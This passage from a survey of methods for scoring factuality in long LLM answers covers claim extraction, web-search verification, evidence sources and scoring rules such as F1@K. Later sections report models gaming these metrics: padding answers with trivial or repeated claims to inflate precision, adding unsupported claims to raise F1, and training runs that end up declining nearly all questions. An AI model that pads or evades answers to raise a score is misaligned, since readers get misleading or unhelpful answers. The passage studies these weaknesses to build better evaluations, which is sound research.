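VeriScore's extractor is designed to avoid over-splitting. Song and colleagues give the example of a statement that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct, which would lose its point if cut into smaller pieces. They therefore define a claim as a single event or state, together with the details, such as time and place, that identify it. The extractor also leaves out statements that nobody could verify.

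Three raters compared VeriScore's claim lists with SAFE's for 120 texts from eight sources, including biographies, Reddit explanations and short stories. They preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 judgements. They complained that SAFE extracted trivial claims such as "3.2 is a number" and vague ones such as "All My Sons has key themes." However, the raters had to choose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore was designed to produce. A preference between two lists also shows little about how much both missed.

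*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) measured omissions directly and introduced Claimify, an extractor that addresses ambiguity. Claimify first removes the unverifiable parts of a sentence, then looks for phrases with more than one possible meaning, and finally splits what remains into claims. For example, a sentence saying that AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at two companies could mean both fields at both companies or one field at each. If the rest of the answer doesn't settle which is meant, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts. It puts inferred context in brackets so that readers can see what it added.

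Metropolitansky and Larson test whether an extracted claim has enough context by writing the fullest possible version of it, searching for evidence on both the original and the fuller version, and comparing the verdicts. Suppose John Smith defended government regulation in a podcast about electric cars, and the extracted claim is only that he supports government regulation. A search might find that he opposes it in healthcare, and the judge would reject a correct statement. A claim about "the court" that stopped the Florida recount needs no more detail, because only one court fits.

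The table compares four extractors on 396 long answers from Microsoft Copilot, and each extractor uses the same GPT-4o model. "DnD" is the one-step method from the DnDScore experiments. The last column uses Google Search.

| Extractor | Claims that follow from the text | Checkable details captured | Claims with enough context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 78.3% |
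| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 78.4% |

VeriScore's claims are faithful to the text but omit 44% of its checkable details. A precision score based on them can therefore be too high or too low, depending on how accurate the omitted details are compared with the rest. DnD captures the most checkable details, but about one in nine of its claims doesn't follow from the text.

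Claimify has the best balance, although its lead on context is only about two points. Roughly a fifth of each extractor's claims lacked context that mattered. Some of these claims got the right verdict for the wrong reason. For example, "Miller has been described as an architect" could come from a sentence about Stephen Miller and Donald Trump's immigration policy, but a search could confirm it with a page about a John Miller who designs buildings. These figures come from GPT-4o prompts and a single dataset, but Metropolitansky and Larson reviewed samples by hand and agreed with 97% of the labels for captured details.

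### Two proposals from 2026

If a claim keeps all its details, one wrong detail makes the whole claim fail. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) try to avoid this in *TriQua* without losing the context. Their example is a statement that France has 64.5 million people as of 2026, not counting its overseas departments. TriQua stores the population as a core fact and attaches the year and the exclusion as qualifiers. The judge sees the whole claim but marks which part is wrong, and each part counts separately. If only the year is wrong, one of the three units fails, whereas VeriScore would reject the entire claim.

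Liu and colleagues compared the resulting scores with human ones for 157 of ChatGPT's biographies from the FActScore study. With the largest Qwen model as extractor and judge, TriQua's scores were off by 8.2 points on average and VeriScore's by 9.0. RefChecker, which splits everything into bare subject-relation-object triples, was off by 8.5. TriQua had the smallest error with all five models they tried, but it always beat VeriScore by less than a point.

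*ElementCheck* instead keeps sentences whole where possible. It identifies the people, places and things in a sentence and links those that a factual statement connects. If the links connect all of them, with no two more than three links apart, the judge checks the whole sentence. Otherwise it checks each link separately and runs new searches for those it can't settle.

The test set, FastFact-Sent, has 5,020 sentences from 380 model answers, with labels that come from human-checked claims. With GPT-4o-mini, ElementCheck verified an average of 17.5 sentences per answer, while VeriScore verified 33.6 claims. On the sentences that both methods and a third, FastFact, covered, ElementCheck better distinguished supported, refuted and unproven statements. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each label, was 57.1%, compared with 51.8% for VeriScore. With only two labels, supported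 and not supported, ElementCheck scored 73.8% and VeriScore 74.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Factual precision uses only those two labels, so ElementCheck would mainly reduce the computation needed to calculate it. The rule for choosing which sentences to split also matters less than the design suggests. When the same share of sentences received the detailed check, the network rule did at most about one point better than random selection or simple counts of words or names.

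### Different lists from the same answer

Even with a fixed method, the list of claims can change from one run to the next. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* scored the same answers twice with VeriScore, and the two runs produced identical claim lists for fewer than half of them. A different list isn't necessarily worse, since the model may have reworded a claim or merged two. But any change in the number of claims can change the precision calculated for the same answer.

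The effect of splitting on scores is hard to isolate, because searches and verdicts also vary between runs. In the same work, repeating the SAFE evaluation of one model on 64 prompts changed its combined precision and recall score by 1.5 points, with a confidence interval of −2.1 to +5.0 points for the difference. An apparent gain of 2.7 points from a training method, measured in separate sessions, could therefore have been noise. Scoring both models together on 190 prompts showed a gain of about the same size that was statistically significant. Comparing models in one session on the same prompts removes some of the noise, but each answer still has its own imperfect list of claims.

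The lists also contain items that shouldn't count. In a biography of Jessie Mae Brown Beavers, VeriScore counted "a community leader" and "an community leader" as two supported claims. It also accepted bare song titles from a biography of the singer Mindy Smith. Two people independently checked 300 claims, and both judged that 24 of them were not claims. The sample had equal numbers of claims with each combination of labels, so this 8% doesn't estimate the overall rate. But it suggests a problem that checking only for faithfulness would miss, because a duplicate can still be faithful to the answer.

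### Does finer splitting improve the verdicts?

Magomere and colleagues compared extractors by how often the final verdict on a sentence, passage or answer matched the human label. They averaged the results over six test settings:

| Extractor | Claims per input | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DyDecomp | 1.7 | 64.7% |
| Magomere and colleagues | 8.1 | 71.4% |
| VeriScore | 8.3 | 69.6% |
| FActScore | 22.9 | 64.3% |

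The middle of the range did best, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. Magomere and colleagues trained their extractor with feedback from the judge used in the test, and DyDecomp used different models from the others.

The scoring rule also penalizes fine splits. In four of the six settings, a text passed only if all its claims did. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, independently of one another. A true sentence then passes 86% of the time if the extractor makes three claims from it, but only 57% if it makes eleven, about the average for FActScore's extractor on single sentences. Factual precision doesn't have this problem, because each wrong rejection lowers the count of supported claims by only one.

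Very coarse splits can make a checker miss unsupported answers. On long Copilot answers, DyDecomp recognised 94% of the supported answers but only 8% of the unsupported ones. Magomere and colleagues suggest that a search based on a large block of text is less likely to find evidence against one detail in it.

TriQua provides the most direct evidence that finer counting helps. When Liu and colleagues counted each core fact and its qualifiers as one unit instead of several, the average gap from the human scores grew by 1.0 to 1.8 points, depending on the model. However, the human scores came from FActScore's small claims, each with equal weight, so methods that count in a similar way have an advantage on this test, whether or not their scores are more useful to a reader.

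Splitting helps less when the text is short and the evidence is already available. On a collection of such claims, the largest Qwen model had an F1 score of 86.2 without splitting, compared with 85.9 with TriQua, 83.6 with VeriScore and 81.1 with RefChecker. A smaller Qwen model scored about four points higher without splitting than with TriQua. Splitting helps more with long answers, partly because the evidence for one paragraph may be spread over many pages.

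Splitting answers very finely adds easy claims. In a study by Magomere and colleagues, three raters judged the claims that extractors produced from 25 answers. They found that FActScore's lists were about as complete as the best ones, but almost every sentence had overlapping claims. One of the trivial claims was that a date is a date. The Core results suggest that such claims change average precision by only a few points, so their main effect is usually to add searches and verdicts.

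The evidence favours splitting an answer until each detail that could be wrong on its own gets a separate verdict, while still giving the judge the context. People can still disagree about what counts as a detail. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that a claim about plastic bag bans in California and New York can be split into one claim per state, and then into further claims such as "California exists". They left how finely claims are split out of their evaluation because they saw no clear point at which to stop.

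## Checking claims by web search

FActScore can check a biography against the subject's Wikipedia page, but an answer about battery chemistry or medieval castles has no corresponding page, so the checker has to find its own evidence. The best-known method is SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2024. It uses a language model to search Google and judge each claim by the results. Later methods follow the same plan but change what they search for, how much they read, and in which cases they search.

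### How SAFE works

SAFE's designers also created LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long answers. According to DailyAI, it contains 2,280 questions on 38 topics, all written by GPT-4. Some questions are about concepts and others about particular objects, such as a person or place. Each prompt ends with a request for as many details and examples as possible.

SAFE checks an answer in five steps:

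1. **Extraction.** A language model splits each sentence into claims.
2. **Revision.** The model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own.
3. **Relevance.** The model decides whether the claim helps to answer the question. If an answer about the Eiffel Tower mentions that the Nile is in Egypt, that claim drops out.
4. **Search.** The model writes a Google query, reads the results, and uses them to write the next query.
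5. **Verdict.** The model reads the collected results and labels the claim as supported or not supported.

The fourth step lets SAFE follow up on partial evidence. For the claim that Edda Varnholm began teaching at Lund in 1921, a first search might confirm only that she taught there. The model could then search for the date of her appointment.

This makes SAFE slow and expensive. In *FaStfact*, Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) counted the model calls each method needs. By their formula, an answer with 14 sentences and 23 claims would take 198 calls and 115 searches if SAFE ran five searches per claim. Bang and colleagues report that the original version kept costs down by using GPT-3.5-turbo, a cheap model even then. When Song and colleagues ran SAFE with GPT-4, processing 100 claims one after another took 35 minutes. The fixed instructions for the second and third steps alone cost about $1.70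 per 100 claims.

The relevance check also removes claims that it should keep. Song and colleagues ran SAFE's first three steps on five texts, and the check discarded 11% of 211 claims. They judged 58% of the discarded claims to be relevant. One gave the construction dates of a castle in Siracusa, which the writer had offered as an example in an answer about how beautifully decorated castles once looked. The other 42% were tautologies or not claims at all, which a better extractor would not have produced.

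### The dispute over "superhuman" checking

Researchers compared SAFE's verdicts with human ones on about 16,000 claims. According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, the verdicts matched on 72% of them. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and found that SAFE was right in 76. SAFE cost about one-twentieth as much as the human checkers. The researchers concluded that language models can achieve "superhuman" performance at this task.

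Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the field's claims, objected that "superhuman" might only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker". He said this was like calling 1985 chess software superhuman. VentureBeat agreed that the comparison should have included expert fact-checkers.

The human verdicts came from the FActScore study. Its annotators had fact-checking experience, so Marcus's description somewhat understates their expertise. But they could use only Wikipedia, and some of the verdicts counted as errors may have been correct based on that source alone. A system with web search could correctly judge a claim like the one about Hibo Wardere's memoir without being better than the annotators at weighing evidence.

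The sample of 100 covered only disagreements, so it doesn't measure how often SAFE and the annotators agreed on a wrong verdict. If they were right every time they agreed, SAFE's accuracy was about 93% and the annotators' about 79%, but both figures are upper limits. The comparison also used only biographies, so, as Song and colleagues point out, it doesn't establish how well SAFE works on the other subjects in LongFact.

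### One search per claim

Song and colleagues published VeriScore a few months after SAFE. It drops SAFE's revision and relevance steps because its extractor is meant to produce only self-contained, verifiable claims. It also replaces SAFE's series of queries with a single search for the claim itself. The judge model then reads the title, link and snippet (the short extract a search engine shows under each link) of up to ten results.

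A claim counts as supported only if the search results support every part of it and contradict none. It is contradicted if a result conflicts with a part that no other result supports. Otherwise it is inconclusive, either because the results don't cover some part of the claim or because they conflict with one another.

Song and colleagues had three people apply these rules to 320 claims and their search results:

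| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 176 | 55% |
| Contradicted | 9 | 2.8% |
| Inconclusive, part of the claim not covered | 128 | 40% |
| Inconclusive, results conflict | 7 | 2.2% |

Because so few claims were contradicted, VeriScore merges the last three rows into one label, "unsupported". In this sample, the label would cover 144 claims, only nine of which the evidence contradicted. A low VeriScore therefore mostly reflects claims that the search did not settle, rather than claims shown to be false.

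The task was reasonably clear to people. The three annotators agreed unanimously on 82% of the 50 claims they all judged. GPT-4o was the most balanced of the judge models that Song and colleagues tried, with an F1 score of 84.1 out of 100 overall and 73.1 on unsupported claims.

Running VeriScore with commercial models is still expensive. Checking 400 of GPT-4o's answers cost $1,038, or about $2.60 each. FActScore's human annotators cost $4 per biography, though GPT-4o's answers were often longer than the biographies. Song and colleagues therefore trained small open models to extract and verify claims. Other researchers have since used a stronger judge instead. For example, *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the judge. A better judge can draw more from the search snippets but is still limited to the facts they contain.

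### How a true claim becomes an error

One of the inconclusive claims was "Google Angular supports dependency injection." The claim is true. Google maintains Angular, a set of tools for building web applications, and Angular supports a programming technique called dependency injection.

VeriScore enters the claim into Google, which returns a page from Angular's documentation. None of the search snippets mentions that Angular belongs to Google. That fact appears in a notice at the bottom of the page, but VeriScore never opens the page. Because this part of the claim lacks support, the verdict is "inconclusive", which the scoring rule counts as "unsupported". If the answer contained nine other claims and all of them passed, its precision would be 90%, the same as if the model had invented an Angular feature instead.

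Opening the page would have resolved this case, but it may not resolve many others. Song and colleagues took 15 inconclusive claims and read the full pages behind the snippets. Only the Angular claim could be verified that way. Two others were too vague to check, including one about archaeologists who found Roman weapons "on a sweltering summer afternoon". The researchers searched further for the remaining 12 and found only weak evidence against one and nothing decisive on the rest.

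Sometimes the search finds the right evidence but the judge misses it. One answer included the claim that long trains can have extra locomotives along their length to spread the pulling force. A snippet described this practice but called the locomotives "DPUs", short for distributed power units. The judge did not make the connection and rejected the claim.

Claims about causes and broad trends are especially hard to support from search snippets. A search may confirm that Chuck Norris won a karate championship and that people regard him as a great martial artist, but not that the win "solidified" his reputation. Answers that explain things contain many such claims, so they can score lower than answers that list names and dates, even when both are equally accurate.

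### Extraction and checking in one pass

VeriScore takes about 100 seconds to score an average answer of 14 sentences and 23 claims, using 37 model calls and 23 searches. That is too slow for uses such as training, where a system may have to score many thousands of answers. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses one small model, based on Llama 3.1 8B and trained to extract and check all the claims at once.

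VeriFastScore searches the web before extracting claims, using each sentence of the answer as a query. This takes 14 searches instead of 23 and cuts search costs by 39%. The model then receives the whole answer and all the snippets (about 186) and writes a list of claims with a verdict for each.

Rajendhran and colleagues report that this method is 6.6 times faster than VeriScore. The average times they give, about 104 seconds per answer for VeriScore and 23 for this method, imply a ratio closer to 4.5, so the higher figure may be an average of the speedups on individual answers. The two methods' scores correlated at 0.80 across answers and 0.94 across twelve models. GPT-4o, prompted to do the same task with three worked examples, reached a correlation of only 0.33 across answers and often failed to extract any claims.

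The methods agree less on individual claims. VeriFastScore reproduced 66% of VeriScore's claims with the same verdict and 17.6% with a different one, and it missed 15%. About one in five of the claims that both methods found got a different verdict, partly because the methods used different evidence. Only 17% of the web pages that VeriScore found by searching for claims also appeared when VeriFastScore searched for sentences.

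These figures measure agreement with VeriScore, not accuracy. VeriFastScore was trained on VeriScore's verdicts, so it may have learned VeriScore's mistakes. For a more direct test, the first author reviewed 401 claims that VeriFastScore extracted from 21 answers. All the claims came from the text, and most of the verdicts were right, but the model had missed claims in 29% of the answers.

### Fewer searches and longer evidence

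FaStFact, a method from Wan and colleagues, reduces the number of searches by relying on the judge model's memory. The judge extracts the claims and labels each one as supported, unsupported or irrelevant, or chooses a hedged label such as "likely supported" or "unsure". The system accepts a label without searching only if it is definite and the judge gave it a probability above a set threshold. This works well for simple, widely known facts. But if the judge and the model under test share a misconception, the system can accept a false claim as supported without searching.

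For the remaining claims, FaStFact downloads the full web pages instead of relying on snippets. The pages average 7,054 words and the snippets 24. A search tool picks out the passages that best match the claim, and the judge reads those.

Wan and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a false claim that the global smartphone market grew by 27% a year from 2010 to 2015. VeriScore's snippets contained growth rates only for other periods, so its verdict was "not enough evidence". FaStFact found a table of yearly sales, which rose from 297 million phones in 2010 to 1,424 million in 2015, an average increase of about 37% a year. It correctly labelled the claim "refuted". The "refuted" verdict is more informative, but it doesn't affect the precision score, because both verdicts count as unsupported.

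To compare methods, ten annotators corrected the claims and verdicts that FaStFact produced for 400 answers from four models. The next table shows the resulting scores, which combine precision with a measure of how many claims an answer makes. All the methods used the same underlying model.

| Method | Tokens per answer | Score | Gap from human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | | 79.2 | |
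| FaStFact | 5,615 | 78.0 | 1.2 |
| VeriScore | 22,848 | 89.9 | 10.7 |
| SAFE | 49,622 | 96.0 | 16.8 |

FaStFact used about a quarter as many tokens as VeriScore and a ninth as many as SAFE. A token is a word or part of a word, and model providers usually charge by the token.

FaStFact's advantage in accuracy is less certain. The annotators started from its output, and people who correct a list tend to leave much of it as it is, so the human standard may favor FaStFact over the other methods. The average gap from the human scores is also small because larger errors offset each other. FaStFact scored 67.7 on biographies, where the human score was 52.2, and 77.4 on a set of essays, advice and open questions, where the human score was 88.9.

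The annotators agreed with 92.9% of FaStFact's verdicts when the only options were supported, unsupported and irrelevant. Agreement fell to 85.3% with finer labels, which distinguish refuted claims from those with too little evidence. It was lowest for biographies, at 68.7%, even though researchers have studied that type of text most.

### Changing the evidence source

All these methods depend on what the search returns. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues compared web search with Wikipedia on the untrained Llama model discussed earlier and on versions of it trained with each of five methods meant to make models more factual. They scored all the results with VeriScore.

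Checking claims against Wikipedia instead of the web lowered precision by about 20 points for every training method that still produced long answers, and by a similar amount for the untrained model. The web also supported nearly all the claims that Wikipedia supported, so the switch mainly removed evidence.

The resulting change in the ranking could reverse a conclusion about whether a method improves precision. Two of the methods, FLAME and FactGRPO, had slightly lower precision than the untrained model with web search but higher precision with Wikipedia. FactGRPO's lead with Wikipedia was statistically significant, so someone who used only Wikipedia would conclude that it improves precision.

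In an earlier test for *FactAlign* (2024), Huang and Chen replaced Google with a Wikipedia search tool in SAFE and reported very little effect on the results. Their counts of supported and unsupported claims had correlations of 0.93 and 0.82, respectively, with SAFE's own counts. But highly correlated counts can still differ greatly, as the scores from FActScore's two estimators did. The test also used LongFact questions, and Wikipedia probably covers their subjects better than it covers obscure people.

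Comparisons between similar models can give similar results when the source changes. Amatya and colleagues measured the training gain mentioned earlier, about 2.7 points, for the model that Huang and Chen had released. With a collection of 33 million Wikipedia passages, the gain was 3.1 points. The result may have been more stable because that collection covers far more than a single article.

Absolute scores are much less stable, and they depend on more than the evidence source. Amatya and colleagues found that using a version of LongFact regenerated in 2026 shifted the scores of identical models by about 19 points. A published score therefore means little without the prompt version and evidence source.

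### An audit of 300 claims

Amatya and colleagues also used their 300-claim audit, which had found non-claims in VeriScore's lists, to check whether VeriScore's verdicts matched its evidence. The two annotators labelled 50 claims from the untrained model and 50 from each of the five training methods. Two thirds of the claims came from biographies and the rest from answers to general questions. For each claim, the annotators saw the prompt, the surrounding sentences and up to ten search results, but not VeriScore's verdict. They could not use their own knowledge or run new searches.

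Where the two annotators gave a claim the same label, VeriScore's label matched theirs 84% of the time. The annotators agreed with 97% of its acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. VeriScore therefore seems too strict, and Amatya and colleagues conclude that its precision scores are, if anything, too low.

The effect could be large. Suppose VeriScore accepts 35 of 100 claims, about its average for the untrained model's biographies. If 97% of the acceptances and 65% of the rejections are right, the evidence supports about 57 of the 100 claims. This estimate is rough because the error rates come from a sample with equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, and they leave out the 22% of claims on which the two annotators disagreed.

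Even the 65% may overstate how well VeriScore judges whether claims are true, because the annotators judged only whether the search results supported a claim. If a claim was true but the search had missed the evidence, as with the Angular example, they would have marked the rejection as correct.

This seems to conflict with the FaStFact comparison, in which VeriScore's scores were too high. But that comparison used a combined score that also depends on the number of claims, and it covered stronger models and different questions. The combined score can still be high when the judge wrongly rejects many claims, if the extractor produces too many easy claims.

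The audit also covered a relevance filter that Amatya and colleagues had added to VeriScore. The annotators agreed with 99% of the filter's decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one. SAFE's relevance check had a similar problem, so such filters can easily remove useful claims along with irrelevant ones.

### When the web page is wrong

Search results can also support false claims. VeriScore instructs its judge model to consider whether a link comes from a trustworthy source, but leaves the decision to the model. One worked example in the instructions, about whether Vikings carried livestock in their longships, shows a search result from Quora, a website where anyone can answer questions.

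Longer evidence brings in more errors as well as more facts. The website where FaStFact found the correct table of smartphone sales also had a passage claiming that manufacturers shipped 43 billion phones in 2023, although the table listed sales of about 1.34 billion for that year. A judge given only the passage about shipments could have accepted a figure more than thirty times too high.

Web searches can also return pages about different people with the same name. Song and colleagues' three annotators each reached a different verdict on whether Jessica Barboza was born in São Paulo. A Wikipedia article listed Maracaibo, Venezuela, as the birthplace of a woman with that name, while a Facebook profile under the same name mentioned São Paulo. Both sources could be accurate, but only one could be about the person in the answer.

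One remedy is to screen websites before reading them. *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (2025) describes a system that excludes sites whose ratings for factual reporting and political bias fall below set thresholds. The system then extracts passages from the full pages and records each passage's web address and credibility rating. Screening should reduce false acceptances, but it could increase false rejections, because the only page that confirms an obscure fact may be on a site with no rating.

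If a website publishes a chatbot's mistake, a later search may return that page as evidence for the same false claim. Several pages that copied the mistake could look like independent confirmation. A site's rating would help only if its publisher checked the text, since the rating applies to the site and not to the claim.

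## From verdicts to a score: what each rule rewards

Once a checker has labelled every claim in an answer, a scoring rule turns the labels into a number. Two rules can rank the same answers in opposite orders using the same labels. The choice of rule matters most when developers train a model to raise its score, because training reinforces whatever the rule rewards.

### One set of verdicts, two rankings

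Suppose an answer makes T claims and the evidence source supports S of them. Factual precision is S/T. Recall at K is S/K, up to a maximum of 1, where K is a target number of supported claims. F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two:

> F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so an answer needs both reasonable precision and recall to score well. If S is zero, Song and colleagues set F1@K to zero.

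A question about Edda Varnholm could get three different answers. The first gives three facts. The second makes 20 claims, 12 of which have support. The third makes 80 claims, 40 of which have support.

| Answer | Precision | Recall at 20 | F1@20 | Recall at 64 | F1@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 supported | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 12 of 20 supported | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
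| 40 of 80 supported | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

Precision ranks the shortest answer first, while F1@20 ranks the longest first, although the longest contains 40 unsupported claims and the shortest has none. Raising K to 64 keeps the F1 order but widens the gap between the longest and middle answers. The longest leads by 0.07 at K = 20 and scores almost twice as much as the middle one at K = 64.

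As long as S is no greater than K, F1@K simplifies to 2S/(T + K). One more claim then raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is greater than S/(T + K), which is half the current F1@K. That threshold is 30% for the 20-claim answer and 13% for the three-claim answer. Adding eight claims to the 20-claim answer, each with a 50% chance of being supported, would give an expected 16 supported claims out of 28. Precision would fall from 60% to 57%, but F1@20 would rise from 0.60 to 0.67.

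Precision has a much higher threshold. An extra claim helps only if it is more likely to be supported than the average claim already in the answer, so an answer with perfect precision can't gain from more claims. F1@K behaves the same way once an answer has K supported claims, because recall can't rise further.

Real models show the same conflict. Huang and Chen compared several models on LongFact, with K set to 100, when they introduced the training method *FactAlign*. They report that GPT-3.5 made 52 claims per answer with 89% precision, while OLMo-7B, a small open model, made 132 with 67% precision. OLMo scored 75.4 on F1@100 and GPT-3.5 scored 61.6. These averages imply roughly 44 unsupported claims per answer for OLMo and about six for GPT-3.5. LongFact prompts call for as many details as possible, so some reward for length is fair there, but it would be harder to defend for someone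 who wanted a quick answer.

### Choosing K

K is supposed to represent how many supported facts a user wants, but designers often derive it from what models happen to write.

Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims that the models in their comparison made on each type of prompt. K ranged from 11 for prompts from chatbot conversations to 32 for LongFact. They warn that this rule penalizes a model for short, direct answers if the others in the comparison are wordy. For example, the later of two GPT-3.5 versions wrote about 9 sentences per answer and scored 43.5 on average, while the earlier one wrote about 16 and scored 56.0. Song and colleagues attribute the later version's low score to the recall it lost by writing less.

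Setting K to a median also makes each model's score depend on which other models are evaluated with it. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya and colleagues rescored the same answers with the values of K that different groups of models would have produced. One group included five variants of a model that gives one-word answers, which lowered the median for biographies to 5. A single model scored alone gave a K of 29. The untrained Llama model's F1@K on the same biographies was 0.44 with K at 5 and 0.33 with K at 29. On general questions, its score fell from 0.68 to 0.57 when K rose from 7 to 24. Both drops, about 0.11, are larger than nearly all the differences between the long-answering models in the study. The ranking changed much less, so an arbitrary K is a bigger problem for comparisons between papers than within one.

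For some tasks the right K is known. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) tests whether a model can write a text that includes all the claims in a given list and no others, so K is the length of the list. For open questions, Jafari and colleagues replace the target K with a set of reference facts for each question. Supported claims outside this set earn no recall, so a model can't reach full recall with unrelated facts.

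In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) dropped K, which they considered semi-arbitrary, and reported the number of supported claims next to precision. This avoids choosing a target, but it gives two numbers where a leaderboard needs one, and it still treats more claims as better.

### What an "I don't know" is worth

Min and colleagues leave abstentions out of FActScore, so a model can raise its score by declining hard prompts. F1@K scores abstentions as zero, which encourages a model to attempt those prompts.

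Under F1@K, declining to answer never scores higher than guessing. Suppose a model has no information about Varnholm and makes up 20 claims about her, one of which happens to be right. With K at 20, its F1@K is 0.05. If the model instead responds that it has no information, it scores zero, even though its reader sees 19 fewer errors.

Short-answer tests have the same problem when they count only correct answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA:

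| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini is slightly better by accuracy alone, even though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. OpenAI proposes penalizing confident errors more than expressions of uncertainty, as some school exams do. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one and a blank gets zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. OpenAI also argues that adding a few tests with such rules won't help much while the main leaderboards continue to reward guesses.

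A penalty for wrong answers can also make a model decline too often. KnowRL, one of the training methods in the study by Amatya and colleagues, gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering scores better on average than declining only if the chance of being right is above two thirds. In four of the study's five KnowRL training runs, the model ended up declining at least 97% of questions. Those runs used a higher learning rate than the KnowRL paper specifies or skipped its preliminary training stage. In the fifth run, which followed the published recipe more closely, the model declined about 0.2% of questions.

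The released KnowRL model declined 93% of a sample of 500 SimpleQA questions, compared with 10% for the model it started from. Its correct answers fell from nine to two, but its reported accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7% because the measure leaves out declined questions.

Answers that contain no checkable claims cause a similar difficulty. Another method, FAITH, led its model to reply to long-form prompts with a word or two, from which VeriScore usually extracted nothing. The model's precision on general questions is 10% if replies with no extracted claims count as zero, and 78% if they are excluded. These figures imply that only about one reply in eight contained a claim, and neither is much use for judging accuracy without that proportion.

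### Equal weights and easy claims

Precision and F1@K give every claim the same weight. If an answer about a medicine makes 20 claims and one is wrong, its precision is 95%, whether the error is in the dose or in the year the manufacturer was founded.

Equal weights also let a model dilute its errors by adding claims that are almost certain to be true, because they are obvious or repeat earlier ones. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a biography of Joe Biden that gets perfect precision by saying ten times that he is human. A subtler version could say that a footballer is a professional player, belongs to a squad and plays in a league.

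Their remedy is Core, the filter mentioned earlier, which sits between claim extraction and checking. It works with any extractor and chooses which claims will count:

1. **Faithfulness.** A language model that recognises when one text implies another checks whether each claim follows from the sentence it came from. The user sets the share of selected claims that must pass.
2. **Repetition.** The same model compares the claims with one another. If one implies another, Core can keep only one of them.
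3. **Informativeness.** The user lists statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "this person exists" or "this person is famous". A second model estimates the probability *p* of each claim given those statements, and the claim's weight is −log *p*. An obvious claim therefore has a weight near zero and a surprising one has a high weight.
4. **Selection.** An optimization program picks the set of claims with the highest total weight that satisfies the first two conditions.

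For example, an extractor might turn one sentence about Michael Collins into four claims: that he was a pilot, that he was the Command Module Pilot, that he held that post on Apollo 11, and that this was in 1969. Each claim implies the ones before it, so Core keeps only one, and the weights favour the most detailed. Core then calculates precision from the remaining claims. The weights affect which claims Core keeps, but they don't make a claim about a drug's dose count for more than one about its packaging.

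To test how far scores can be inflated, Jiang and colleagues trained Mistral and GPT-2 to write biographies that were full of obvious facts or repeated easy ones. They wrote a few examples of each kind and used a Mistral model to generate many more for training. The table shows the precision of Mistral's answers before and after this training.

| Prompts and checker | Ordinary answers | Uninformative | Repetitive |
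|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | 54.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% |
| The same with Core | 49.6% | 36.2% | 21.9% |
| Biographies, SAFE | 61.7% | 84.8% | 80.6% |
| The same with Core | 61.3% | 29.6% | 14.5% |
| Medical questions, SAFE | 83.4% | 83.6% | 87.3% |
| The same with Core | 71.3% | 4.2% | 1.8% |

GPT-2, a 2019 model with very little knowledge of the people in question, scored 82.2% on FActScore by writing uninformative biographies, 28 points more than Mistral scored with ordinary ones. With Core, GPT-2 scored 0.7%.

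Jiang and colleagues also tested whether padding can hide errors. They took ordinary biographies, made about half of the supported claims false, and then added uninformative or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals on FActScore, but they never did when Core was used.

Ordinary answers contain much less padding than these deliberately padded ones. Wanner and colleagues found that Core barely changed average scores on ordinary biographies. The 12-point drop for ordinary medical answers is harder to interpret because there are no human labels showing whether the claims Core removed were trivial.

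Core's informativeness weights alone would also not filter out a claim that is specific, new to the answer and true, but irrelevant to the question. This gap matters for training. Jiang and colleagues describe an optional relevance check to address it.

### Training a model on its score

Developers can use a factuality checker to train a model as well as to grade it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a program scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Over thousands of rounds, training will expose weaknesses in the scoring rule that its designers missed.

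FactAlign, an early example, treats an answer as good if its F1@100 is above a threshold, and a sentence as good if all its claims have support. Huang and Chen also included general training data meant to make answers helpful. The table shows their LongFact results for two of the models they trained.

| Model | F1@100 | Precision | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B before | 61.7 | 77.4% | 67 |
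| Gemma-2B after | 86.5 | 79.6% | 135 |
| Llama-3-8B before | 80.0 | 71.9% | 122 |
| Llama-3-8B after | 87.3 | 78.5% | 133 |

Gemma's score rose by 25 points, but its precision rose by only two. Doubling the number of claims at the old precision would alone have produced the whole gain. By a rough calculation, the "more factual" model made 28 unsupported claims per answer, up from 15. Llama's smaller gain is more convincing because its precision rose by almost seven points and its unsupported claims fell from about 34 to 29 per answer.

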